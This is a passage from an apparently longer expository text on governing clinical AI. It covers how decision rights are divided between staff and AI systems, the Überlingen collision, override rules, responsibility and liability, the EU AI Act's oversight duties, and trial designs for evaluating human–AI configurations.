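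Suppose a ward uses two AI systems for sepsis. System A estimates each patient's risk, and system B recommends antibiotics and fluids. A nurse, a junior doctor and a consultant look after the patients. The hospital might distribute the rights like this:

| Right | System A | System B | Nurse | Junior doctor | Consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | A sepsis assessment | Drugs and fluids | An assessment, with or without an alert | Diagnosis and treatment | Diagnosis and treatment |
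| Decide | Nothing | Nothing | To take blood samples and call a doctor | To give fluids and the first antibiotic dose | To change treatment or move the patient to intensive care |
| Override | Nothing | Nothing | A low score from A | Either system, with a recorded reason | Either system and the junior doctor |
| Stop | Nothing | Nothing | A drip, if the patient reacts badly | Any treatment | Any treatment, and either system on this ward |
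| Reverse | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Own orders | Any order |
| Audit | Supplies its log | Supplies its log | May request an audit | May request an audit | May request an audit |

The nurse can stop a drip even though she has no authority to order one. A short pause usually does less harm than a severe reaction, so the right to stop can go to whoever is at the bedside. The people listed in the table do not carry out the audit because they would all be examining their own work, so the hospital has to give the right to audit to someone outside the ward.

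Software settings can change who holds which role without anyone editing the table. Suppose B's recommendation goes to the pharmacy as an order after ten minutes unless a doctor cancels it. The table still lists B as only proposing, but B in effect decides when doctors are too busy to review the order in time. Such a default would let B start a therapy directly, which one intensive-care doctor in a study described below called "too dangerous".

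Staff can also lose a right in practice. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice, which depends heavily on informal habits. For example, nurses who fear a hostile reception may not use their written right to call.

### Dividing tasks in intensive care

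The table gives the AI systems no right to decide anything, which may be too strict for some tasks. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, asked how far AI should take over six core tasks in intensive care, which they had identified by observing clinicians over 30 morning shifts.

They surveyed 19 data scientists in three rounds. After each round, the participants saw the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and could change their minds. For each task they chose one of four levels:

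- Level 1: AI cannot significantly improve on what people do.
- Level 2: AI helps, but people are always necessary.
- Level 3: AI could do the task alone, but human input makes it more reliable.
- Level 4: AI does the task alone, and people step in only to deal with faults.

The data scientists also said whether AI should be used for each task at all, given the social and ethical concerns.

| Task | Preferred level | Agreement after three rounds | Said AI should be used |
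|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 72.7% | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 90.1% | 92% |
| Diagnosing | 2 | 90.1% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90.1% | 0% |

The researchers also interviewed 61 intensive-care clinicians (25 physicians and 36 nurses). The clinicians did not choose levels, so the study can compare the two groups' reasoning but not their votes. They broadly agreed with the data scientists, except on diagnosis. Nearly half of the data scientists opposed using AI for diagnosis, some because they thought it would threaten doctors' professional identity. The clinicians did not share that worry and wanted diagnostic help as long as they kept the final decision. They were more concerned that software would treat every patient the same way.

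Clinicians wanted either very reliable automation for monitoring or none. One nurse said current systems created a "double effort", because staff had to watch both the patient and the AI. Automation that staff must watch can therefore take more time than doing the task by hand.

The agreement figures are less reliable than they look. Bienefeld and colleagues describe one dissenter as 9.1% of the group, which fits 11 respondents, not 19. On that reading, support for automated monitoring rose from 7 of 11 people to 8 of 11, so one change of mind was enough to pass the study's 70% threshold for consensus. The survey also measured only opinions, and no task was tested with a working system. Some of those opinions soon became dated. Everyone rejected AI for interacting with patients, but patients at a Boston clinic have since described their symptoms to AMIE before an appointment. None of those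 patients was in intensive care.

Bienefeld and colleagues turn their results into a flowchart for managers. If an AI system is almost perfectly reliable and raises no ethical or social concerns, they advise full automation. If it is less reliable, they advise levels 2 or 3, provided that clinicians can interpret its output or that someone else is accountable for it. If neither condition holds, they advise the hospital to keep to level 1 or not use AI. The weak point is that either condition is enough. Moving liability to the manufacturer is fairer to a clinician who can't interpret the output, but it does not make that output safer for the patient.

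### Überlingen and the need for precedence

Dividing tasks clearly does not settle whose instruction to follow when two instructions conflict. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. An air traffic controller and an automatic warning system had given the Tupolev's crew opposite instructions.

The warning system, TCAS, works independently of controllers. The units in two approaching aircraft exchange signals and coordinate their advice, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives the sequence of events. The Tupolev and the Boeing were both at about 36,000 feet.

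| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS advice |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. When the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not notice the Boeing crew's report, part of which coincided with a call from a third aircraft, so he never learned that his instruction conflicted with TCAS.

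Each crew was following its own airline's procedures. The Tupolev's manual gave the controller priority, while the Boeing's operator trained its crews to obey TCAS. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, found that the international and national rules were incomplete, not standardised and "partially contradictory".

The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same rule, whether it put the controller or TCAS first. The Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level under a controller-first rule, and climbed while the Boeing descended under a TCAS-first rule.

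Pilots still had good reason to prefer TCAS, because it coordinated both aircraft and the controller was unaware of its advice. BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so is too dangerous. It also recommended sending TCAS advice to controllers automatically. The same conflict had arisen in January 2001, when a Japanese Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS advice to climb. The sudden manoeuvre that avoided a collision seriously injured nine people. According to the FAA account, Japan's recommendations to the international aviation body were published a few weeks after the Überlingen accident.

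Hospitals can copy aviation's use of a shared rule for conflicting instructions, but not its choice to let the automated system prevail. TCAS intervenes only when a collision seems imminent, whereas most sepsis alerts can be false alarms. A hospital might instead decide in advance who resolves each kind of conflict and what staff do in the meantime. In the earlier example, where a sepsis tool and a heart-failure tool disagree about fluids, the nurse could follow the existing order and call the junior doctor, who would have to examine the patient within ten minutes. The consultant would settle any remaining disagreement.

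### How override rules shape behaviour

When people are allowed to override a system, the effort required can influence how often they do so. Real child-welfare decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide evidence of this. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send the case for investigation. Since 2016, screeners have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. For the highest scores, investigation is the default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

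*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how screeners responded when a software fault made their tool show wrong scores for some calls. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and could sometimes tell that the score did not match it.

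Overrides also changed who was investigated. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of workers' decisions with what the algorithm alone would have recommended. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children's cases was 20% for the algorithm and 9% for the workers. The smaller gap shows that the workers were doing more than approving scores, though it doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate.

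Requiring approval to override the tool makes disagreeing with it more work than agreeing. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed workers and found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how far they relied on the tool. None of these studies randomly assigned the approval rule, so they can't show how many overrides it prevented.

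Whether requiring approval for overrides helps depends on which overrides it prevents. Suppose screeners want to close 20 of 100 high-scoring cases and would be right in 12 of them. If the requirement discourages half of these requests at random, it prevents four mistakes but causes six unnecessary investigations, on average. If it mainly discourages requests that screeners can't justify, it may prevent more mistakes. The county may reasonably accept the extra investigations, because one missed case of serious abuse could outweigh many unnecessary ones.

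The sepsis table has a similar imbalance, because the junior doctor must record a reason to override an AI system but not to follow it. This could encourage doctors to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of both kinds of decision would reduce the pressure to follow the system and give auditors a fairer record.

### Why responsibility is hard to place

Suppose the hospital's laboratory changes the code it uses for lactate, a blood measurement that helps identify sepsis. System A no longer recognises the result and treats it as normal. A patient with sepsis gets a low score, the junior doctor sends him back to bed without antibiotics, and he dies. The laboratory knew about the new code and the developer knew how the software handled missing results, but the doctor knew neither.

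The argument that nobody is fully responsible runs as follows:

1. Many people contributed to the decision, including the developer, the laboratory, the managers who bought the system and the clinicians.
2. None of them had enough knowledge and control to prevent the death.
3. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and done something about it.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for the death, although together they caused it.
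5. The hospital nevertheless requires one clinician to sign for the decision.
6. Therefore, that clinician may take the blame for something she could neither foresee nor control.

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. When the harm comes from a learning machine whose behaviour nobody could predict, they often call the problem a *responsibility gap*. Madeleine Elish describes the nearest human operator, here the clinician, as a *moral crumple zone* who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

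The second premise is the easiest to challenge. Nobody in the example knew enough alone, but the hospital could have required the laboratory to announce code changes, and could have tested the software after each one. A manager who ignored earlier warnings would also have known enough to act. The premise therefore holds in fewer cases than it first seems, and organisations can make it false by arranging for information to reach someone who can use it.

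The third premise concerns blame, which is only one kind of responsibility. A doctor can have a duty to explain her decision to the family even if she did nothing wrong. Courts can make a company or an employer pay compensation without finding that its managers behaved badly. Much of the dispute about responsibility is easier to resolve once these duties can fall on different parties.

Organisations may also fail to notice the problem, because a signature can conceal the shift of influence that Jadad describes. He writes that teams doing high-liability work sometimes hide an AI-led process behind a human sign-off.

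### Who should answer

One view is that the clinician should be held responsible if a patient is harmed. She is the last person who can prevent the harm, she has professional duties to the patient, and the patient knows to ask her for an explanation. One data scientist surveyed by Bienefeld and colleagues argued that AI could never prescribe without a person because it does not take legal liability.

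However, *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on software that writes notes from recorded consultations, warns that formal responsibility does not amount to effective oversight. Clinicians may have to answer for text they did not fully produce, and to find omissions they cannot detect from the text alone. Defenders can reply that clinicians should answer only for what a careful colleague could have checked with the same information and time. This standard is fair to the clinician, but it leaves the patient in the lactate example with no one to claim against.

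A second view divides responsibility among everyone who shaped the decision. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, an opinion article, makes developers responsible for design and known limitations, health systems for local testing and training, and clinicians for appropriate use. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) uses the same three groups. Each group is responsible for what it controls, which gives developers a reason to disclose how their software handles missing data.

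The main objection to sharing responsibility is that each party can blame the others. The developer may say that the hospital changed the data, and the hospital may say that the developer failed to warn it. The family of a patient who died would struggle to work out how much of the blame belongs to each. Supporters answer that logs and version histories can establish what happened, and that the law can let the family recover full compensation from one party, which then claims the others' shares from them. Both answers depend on the parties keeping good records.

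The third view places primary responsibility on the organisation, because the hospital chose the system, connected it to the laboratory, set the staffing and assigned decision rights. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for heart-disease tools, holds that vendors may supply documentation and updates, but the institution remains responsible for authorising and overseeing the system locally.

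Critics of this view worry that clinicians will take less care if their employer always pays, and that a small hospital can't inspect a large company's model. Clinicians would keep their professional duties and could still lose their licences for negligence, which limits the first risk. A hospital that can't inspect the model can still demand test results, negotiate compensation in the contract, or decline to buy the system.

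When a failure came from how the people and AI systems were combined, the organisation is the strongest candidate to pay compensation, because no one else could see or change the whole arrangement. The clinician should still explain her own judgment, and the developer should answer for defects in the product. The organisation needs enough money and expertise to take on this responsibility, so the approach suits a large health system better than a village practice.

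The law is often unclear on these questions. Becker's Hospital Review cites a November 2025 World Health Organization survey of Europe in which fewer than one in ten countries had liability standards for errors by AI systems.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

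These abilities match three of the six rights in the sepsis table. Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every output, so a hospital can comply without reviewing each alert if its oversight is proportionate to the risk.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

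Both people must confirm a match, which makes this a hierarchy of two. It lets through fewer false matches than one person would, but also rejects more true ones. Separate verification matters because the second check adds less protection if the second person simply follows the first. The Act has no equivalent two-person rule for medical AI.

Article 26 sets duties for *deployers*, the organisations that use a high-risk system. A hospital, for example, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The article sets no minimum number of staff or minutes per case, so it does not guarantee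 that reviewers have enough time.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The original Act would have applied them from August 2026 to listed uses, such as remote biometric identification and emergency patient triage, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already had their own safety rules, including many medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

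### Guidance for hospitals in the US and the UK

The United States has no single law on the oversight of clinical AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but not all decision-support software. For example, it does not regulate software that lets clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation and meets certain other conditions. According to Cognizant, the Epic Sepsis Model was used as decision-support software without FDA clearance, and only hospitals governed it. The organisation that chose to install such a tool therefore holds the right to audit it.

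The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. Its recommendations include a formal governance structure, local checks for risk and bias, continued quality monitoring, and confidential reporting of safety events. In August 2025, the FDA finalised guidance on how manufacturers can plan and test future changes to AI-enabled devices. A hospital still has to find out when an update arrives and whether it affects how the device performs locally.

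In England, the NHS clinical risk standard DCB0160 requires organisations that deploy health software to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician with suitable training. The officer oversees a record of possible hazards and approves the safety case before the software goes live. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. NHS trusts usually pay compensation for their employees' negligence, so UK practice already separates professional responsibility from the duty to pay.

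### Oversight after launch

Approving a clinical AI system before launch can't protect patients if a laboratory code changes a year later. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies found none with a formal mechanism for continued oversight by clinicians, although nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing.

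The article overstates this result when it claims that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. The studies reported no formal mechanism, but some hospitals may have had one that the researchers left out. Yesil also doesn't identify the review, so readers can't check how it chose the 12 studies or what it counted as formal. Even if all 12 lacked oversight and were a random sample, about a fifth of all deployments could still have it.

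A larger body of research gives some support to the concern. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of clinical AI after the development stage and found limited direct evidence on live monitoring. Hospitals may be doing more monitoring than researchers have published.

An organisation can separate the right to audit an AI tool from the right to decide on its use. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* describes an independent assurance lab at Mount Sinai in New York, which has more than 100 AI uses in operation. The lab tests higher-risk tools for performance, bias and unintended harm, makes a recommendation to the governance team, and monitors the tools after launch.

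At Inova Health in Virginia, the leader who sponsored an AI tool was previously also the person who completed the tool's ethics assessment. Inova has since adopted a central management platform. Inova has about 70 AI features and adds at least 12 a month, which would double the total in about six months. Someone has to monitor each new feature, and a committee that meets quarterly could face 36 of them at each meeting.

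*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner for each tool and an oversight body with expertise in medicine, data, safety, privacy and law. Before launch, the body would approve who the tool is for, which uses are prohibited, what to monitor and how staff should report incidents. A new software version, a changed data source or a different group of patients would trigger a reassessment. The change of code in the lactate example would have counted as a changed data source, but it would have triggered a reassessment only if someone had told the owner.

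The owner also needs the authority to act on the monitoring results. *From Algorithm to Bedside* advises clinicians to ask for a documented process for disabling or modifying a tool. For system A, that document would have to state who can switch it off overnight, how the ward will check for sepsis while it is off, and who must agree before it is switched back on.

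## How these arrangements are studied

To find out whether a different arrangement would help patients, researchers have to study the people and the AI systems together, as a team, a ward or a whole pathway from first symptom to treatment. In sepsis care, for example, they could test whether patients do better when nurses call the consultant directly, or when two doctors give their answers before either sees the AI model's score. Monitoring the model can only show whether its predictions are still accurate.

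### Why single decisions are too small a unit

Most medical trials assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect *interference*, and it is common on a busy ward.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that readers who can't see the first opinion recall more women and find more cancers than readers who can. A second reader's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on what the first reader thought. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) notes that proposals for a "human in the loop" tend to describe one decision-maker, while in hospitals a team often oversees a decision. For instance, a consultant questions a junior doctor about the reasons for a plan, and the answers show how much the junior knows. An experiment with one doctor at a screen doesn't include this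 questioning.

The workload from one case also affects other cases. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) models trials in which patients sometimes need help from a limited number of staff. Its main example is Keheala, a programme in Kenya whose staff contact tuberculosis patients who have not confirmed that they took their medicine. Once the staff are fully occupied, each extra patient makes the others wait, and the programme helps everyone less. With a fixed number of staff, the trial's *power*, its chance of detecting a real effect, first rises and then falls as more patients join.

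The same thing can happen in a trial of AI alerts. The specialist in the queueing example spends an average of 10 minutes on each case, so at 2.5 calls an hour the average wait is about 7 minutes. If the trial recruits twice as many patients and the calls double to 5 an hour, the average wait rises to 50 minutes. The researchers could then conclude that the alerts don't work when the only problem was too few specialists. Boutilier and colleagues ask researchers running such trials to report how quickly patients got the service, as well as the effect on their health.

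### Recombining recorded judgments

The confirmation-tree results come from simulated groups. For *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues applied the tree's rule to every ordered pair of people who had judged the same case without AI help. They then calculated how often the final answer was right for each case and averaged over the cases.

This method is cheap, and researchers can try many rules on the same data. It also preserves some of the overlap in people's errors, because everyone in a group judged the same case. But it can make a dataset look larger than it is. In the smallest of the ten datasets, 20 dermatologists judged 24 images. Their 480 judgments produce 380 ordered pairs per image, or 9,120 artificial groups. Adding pairings makes the results depend less on who happens to be paired with whom, but they still depend just as much on which images the study happened to use.

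The recorded judgments also have to be independent, and the second readers' judgments in the mammogram simulation by Sharma and colleagues may not have been.

The main assumption is that people would give the same answer in a real group as they gave alone. They may answer differently if they know that a case is disputed or that someone else will check it.

Recombining judgments that people made alone cannot show how knowing about a disagreement changes the tie-breaker's behaviour, and even a small change can matter a good deal. In the earlier screening example, two people and an AI, each with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, formed a tree with 89.6% sensitivity and 97.2% specificity. Suppose that knowing about the disagreement makes the tie-breaker more willing to flag, so that on these cases their sensitivity is 90% and their specificity 80%. The tree's sensitivity rises to 92.8% and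 its specificity falls to 95.4%. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, the tree would find about two more cancers and raise about 179 more false alarms.

### Reader studies with live arbitration

In a reader study, clinicians judge old cases under controlled conditions. The NHS arbitration study by Warren and colleagues combined recorded first readings with new arbitration, so it could test how people respond to a real disagreement.

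The arbitrators worked in pairs on batches of ten cases. The pairs changed according to who was available, as they do in the clinic. Each batch mixed cases from the human and AI arms in the same proportions as in the centre's whole caseload. The researchers had the new pairs judge the human-arm cases too, instead of reusing the original arbitration decisions, so any effect of judging cases outside normal hours and without real consequences would apply to both arms. They also grouped decisions by pair in the analysis, because a pair may be strict or lenient on every case they share.

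Only the arbitration took place during the study. The first readers had given their opinions years earlier, without AI, so the study couldn't show whether they would read differently with an AI as their partner. The arbitrators had trained on 100 cases that showed the AI's decision and the right answer, but they hadn't had months of daily use to learn when to trust it. They also knew which cases involved AI.

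*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a way to study how knowing the source of a mark affects the people reviewing it. Four radiologists reviewed a first reader's marks on mammograms from 220 women. They knew whether the marks came from a radiologist or an AI system for only half of the cases. Comparing the two halves can separate people's reaction to a mark from their reaction to its source. However, the set had a higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening, which may make readers more willing to flag cases.

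### Trials that randomise wards

A trial can introduce the new configuration in some wards or hospitals and not in others. Everyone on a ward then works in the same way, and the results reflect the delays and habits that reader studies leave out.

The trial of CONCERN, an early-warning system, randomised hospital units rather than individual patients. CONCERN estimates a patient's risk from patterns in nurses' records, since nurses tend to check and document more when they are worried. If the trial had randomised individual patients, the same nurses would have cared for patients with and without a score, and seeing the scores might have changed how they kept records for all their patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that the trial covered 74 units in two health systems and 60,893 hospital encounters over a year,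 about half of them with the system.

The protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists deaths in hospital, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unexpected transfers to intensive care and readmissions within 30 days as outcomes. The trial covered general medical, surgical and critical care units. According to the copy of its registration at Veeva, a software company, it left out emergency departments and cancer units, among others, and nobody was blinded to the allocation.

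Randomising wards has a statistical price. Patients on the same ward share staff, equipment and routines, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and each extra patient adds less new information. The usual measure of this similarity is ρ, the share of the variation in an outcome that comes from differences between wards. If each ward has m patients, the trial needs more patients than an individually randomised one by a factor called the *design effect*:

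design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 wards of 200 patients and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98. The 4,000 patients therefore provide as much information as 4,000 / 4.98, or about 800, independent patients. Adding patients to each ward improves precision much less than adding wards.

| Wards | Patients per ward | Total patients | Design effect | Equivalent independent patients |
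|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 4.98 | About 800 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 8.98 | About 890 |
| 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 4.98 | About 1,610 |

With 20 wards and ρ = 0.02, a trial cannot provide more information than 20 / 0.02 = 1,000 independent patients would, however many patients it enrols. A larger ρ would lower this limit, and researchers rarely know ρ precisely before a trial begins.

Some hospitals compare results before and after they install a system, without randomisation. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes a study that compared 705 days before the introduction of a sepsis model called COMPOSER with 145 days after. Such a study can't separate the model's effect from anything else that changed between the two periods. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every ward eventually gets the new system but starts at a randomly chosen time,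 so researchers can compare wards that have it with wards still waiting.

A ward trial shows whether the whole package made a difference under the trial's staffing, but not which part was responsible. Staff who work on several wards can also carry new habits to the control group, which makes the two groups more alike.

### Observing work in place

Observers can find out what people actually do, including things that no outcome measure would record, as in the study of ward escalation by Ede and colleagues. Morgan and colleagues suggest what such observers might look for, using the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's framework for describing the rules people really follow, written or not. These rules cover who holds which position, who may enter it, what information people get and how several opinions become one decision.

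Observation is harder when several people each use their own AI tools. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes one attempt to observe such work outside medicine. Twelve researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce a paper using several AI tools. A silent observer in each team recorded each use of AI and whether the team accepted, changed or rejected the output. Participants also gave their own accounts in short surveys during the session and a debriefing at the end.

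The observers recorded 33 uses of AI but no outcome for 27 of them. A participant may have decided privately, postponed the decision, or made it while the observer was busy with someone else. A hospital team spread over several rooms would be even harder to follow. Staff may also behave more carefully when someone is watching, and a few teams are too small a sample to estimate how common a problem is. Observation is more useful for discovering how an arrangement fails.

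### Simulating queues and agents

Simulation lets researchers try arrangements that would be too slow, expensive or dangerous to test on patients. In the queue model by Boutilier and colleagues, patients move between doing well and needing help, and a fixed number of staff attend to those in need. Before recruiting patients for a trial, researchers can use the model to work out how many staff the trial requires.

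Boutilier and colleagues use a rule from queueing theory to choose the number of staff. If the work would keep R people busy on average, a service needs about R + β√R people. A larger β means shorter waits. With β = 1, a service with enough work for 4 people needs 6 staff, and one with enough work for 16 needs 20 rather than 24. A larger trial can therefore run with fewer staff per patient.

An *agent-based* simulation gives simulated people (the "agents", not to be confused with AI agents) rules of behaviour and lets them interact. Brookings' *The human factor* (2024) describes a model of patients who can consult an AI system for treatment advice. Patients are more likely to consult it if they are sicker or trust it more, and more likely to follow its advice if they trust it more. The result changes their trust, and they may tell their friends, whose trust changes too. The researchers could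 adjust how accurate the AI was, how much its quality varied and whether it sometimes failed badly.

The model uses no real data, contains no doctors or nurses, and has only one AI tool. It can show what would follow from its rules, but not whether real patients behave that way. A model of a ward would need rules for how quickly nurses answer an alert or how often doctors follow each other, and researchers would first have to measure these on real wards.

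### Analysing logs and hazards

Logs help researchers find where a known failure began. Zhu and colleagues used recorded discussions between AI agents to trace mistakes that could not be seen in the final answers. Hospital logs leave out more, such as what a nurse said on the telephone.

An organisation can also use *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) to look for dangerous situations before they happen. The method grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at MIT on accidents, and it treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts begin with the harms they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of which people and systems can direct which others, and what information comes back. Then they ask how each instruction could become unsafe and what might cause that.

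The table applies those questions to one instruction in the earlier sepsis pathway, the junior doctor's order for antibiotics. The examples are invented.

| How the order could be unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the patient needs it | A patient with sepsis gets no antibiotics | System A treats a missing lactate result as normal |
| Giving it causes harm | An allergic patient gets the drug | System B has no access to the allergy record |
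| It comes too late or in the wrong order | The patient waits two hours | Nurse and doctor each think the other has called |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Antibiotics continue after tests rule out sepsis | No one has the job of reviewing the order |

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can uncover accidents in which every person and machine works as intended. In the Überlingen collision, each crew followed its own airline's procedures, and the danger came from how those procedures interacted. STPA doesn't give probabilities, so a hospital that finds 50 dangerous scenarios must still decide which to address first. Its diagram of who controls what also needs to show how people really work. If nurses routinely bypass the junior doctor at night and nobody tells the analysts, they will analyse an arrangement that the ward doesn't use at night.

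### What a study needs to measure

Accuracy per case is not enough to compare two configurations. A study needs at least the following measures.

| Measure | What to record | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Patient outcomes | Deaths, complications and late diagnoses | Treating a correct label as a benefit to the patient |
| Error correlation | Each participant's answer before seeing the others' | Counting a shared mistake as independent confirmation |
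| Missed and unnecessary escalations | Random checks of unescalated cases, and how often escalation changed the decision | Judging a trigger only by the cases it sent on |
| Time to decision | Time from arrival to action, including the slowest tenth of cases | Hiding long waits at night behind a good average |
| Workload by role | Minutes and interruptions for each kind of staff | Overlooking work that moves from readers to arbitrators |
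| Performance when one participant fails | Accuracy and delay with the AI wrong or offline, or a person absent | Testing the arrangement only on good days |

The data needed to measure error correlation are the easiest to lose, because nobody can recover an independent opinion after a discussion. A simple measure divides the number of joint errors by the number expected if the errors were independent. In the 100-case example at the start, the radiologist and the AI missed the same three patients, and the expected number was 0.8, so the ratio is 3.75. With so few misses, the ratio would be very uncertain, so a real study would need many more patients with the disease.

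A total count of alerts is not enough to measure workload. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models* reports that COMPOSER, an early-warning system, produced 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. Another early-warning system, at two hospitals run by Duke University, produced 175,357 alerts, and nurses ignored 86% of them. Some patients there had more than 100 alerts in 24 hours, which an average over all patients would not show.

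### A trial of two configurations

The trial outlined here compares AI advice with the confirmation tree, using the same staff and AI systems for both. It takes place in 20 emergency departments, each with one AI system that looks for fractures on X-rays and another that ranks waiting patients by urgency.

In the advice configuration, the emergency doctor sees the first system's marks with the image, decides, and may call the duty radiologist. In the tree configuration, the doctor answers without seeing the marks. If the doctor and the first system disagree, the duty radiologist decides without seeing either answer. The ranking system works the same way in both configurations, and neither system changes version or threshold during the trial. Both configurations have the same number of radiologist hours available, and the researchers record how many each uses.

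Every department uses one configuration for eight weeks and then the other, in random order, with two weeks between them for retraining. The researchers randomly select 100 patients from each period for full follow-up, 4,000 in all. Three outside radiologists, who don't know which configuration was in use, review the images along with any later scans and return visits. The main outcome is a wrong decision that affected treatment.

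This *crossover* compares each department with itself, so lasting differences between departments largely cancel out. The design effect becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη

where m is the number of patients per department in each period and η is the similarity between patients who attend the same department in different periods. If ρ is 0.02 and η is 0.016, the design effect is 1 + 1.98 − 1.6 = 1.38, and the 4,000 patients are worth about 2,900 independent ones. If each department had used only one configuration throughout, they would have been worth about 870.

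If the advice configuration led to a wrong decision for 6% of patients and the tree for 4%, the crossover trial would have about a 70% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 27% for the simpler design. Recruiting 26 departments would raise the chance to about 80%.

The weakness of a crossover is that what people learn in the first period can affect how they perform in the second. In a study by He and colleagues, trainees still did better after losing their AI help, so doctors who start with advice may read better when they move to the tree. Randomising the order balances this only if both configurations have equally strong lasting effects. The researchers should also compare the departments on the first period alone, although that comparison would be much less precise.

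Drills with old X-rays would test how staff respond to failures without putting a patient at risk. In one drill the AI clears every image, in another it gives no answer, and in a third the duty radiologist doesn't respond. The drills would show how long staff take to notice each failure and what they do next.

### How rare prospective studies are

Few studies test people and an algorithm together in something like their real working conditions. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) calls these *situated studies* and distinguishes them from *bench studies*, which test an algorithm under idealised conditions. It examined 405 papers on algorithms that support clinical decisions and counted 70 situated studies, of which 31 were prospective.

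Those 31 are under 8% of the 405 papers, but many of the 405 were reviews and commentaries. They are about 19% of the 164 papers that studied a particular algorithm. Even 19% may be too high for the field as a whole, because Wilson and colleagues sought out situated and prospective studies. Their review was not systematic, and they chose many of the papers by following citations, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate. They also left out research on language models because they found little on how these models are used in clinical workflows.

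Silent testing, which Wilson and colleagues call *shadow mode*, is an intermediate step. It provides independent judgments from people and AI, which are needed to study how their errors correlate, but it can't test how the two work together.

About 85% of the situated studies concerned one person with one algorithm. Wilson and colleagues found none in which several people worked with several algorithms, and none in which people and algorithms took part in a decision as peers. MASAI and PRAIM tested larger groups in live breast screening, but the radiologists in each worked with a single AI system.
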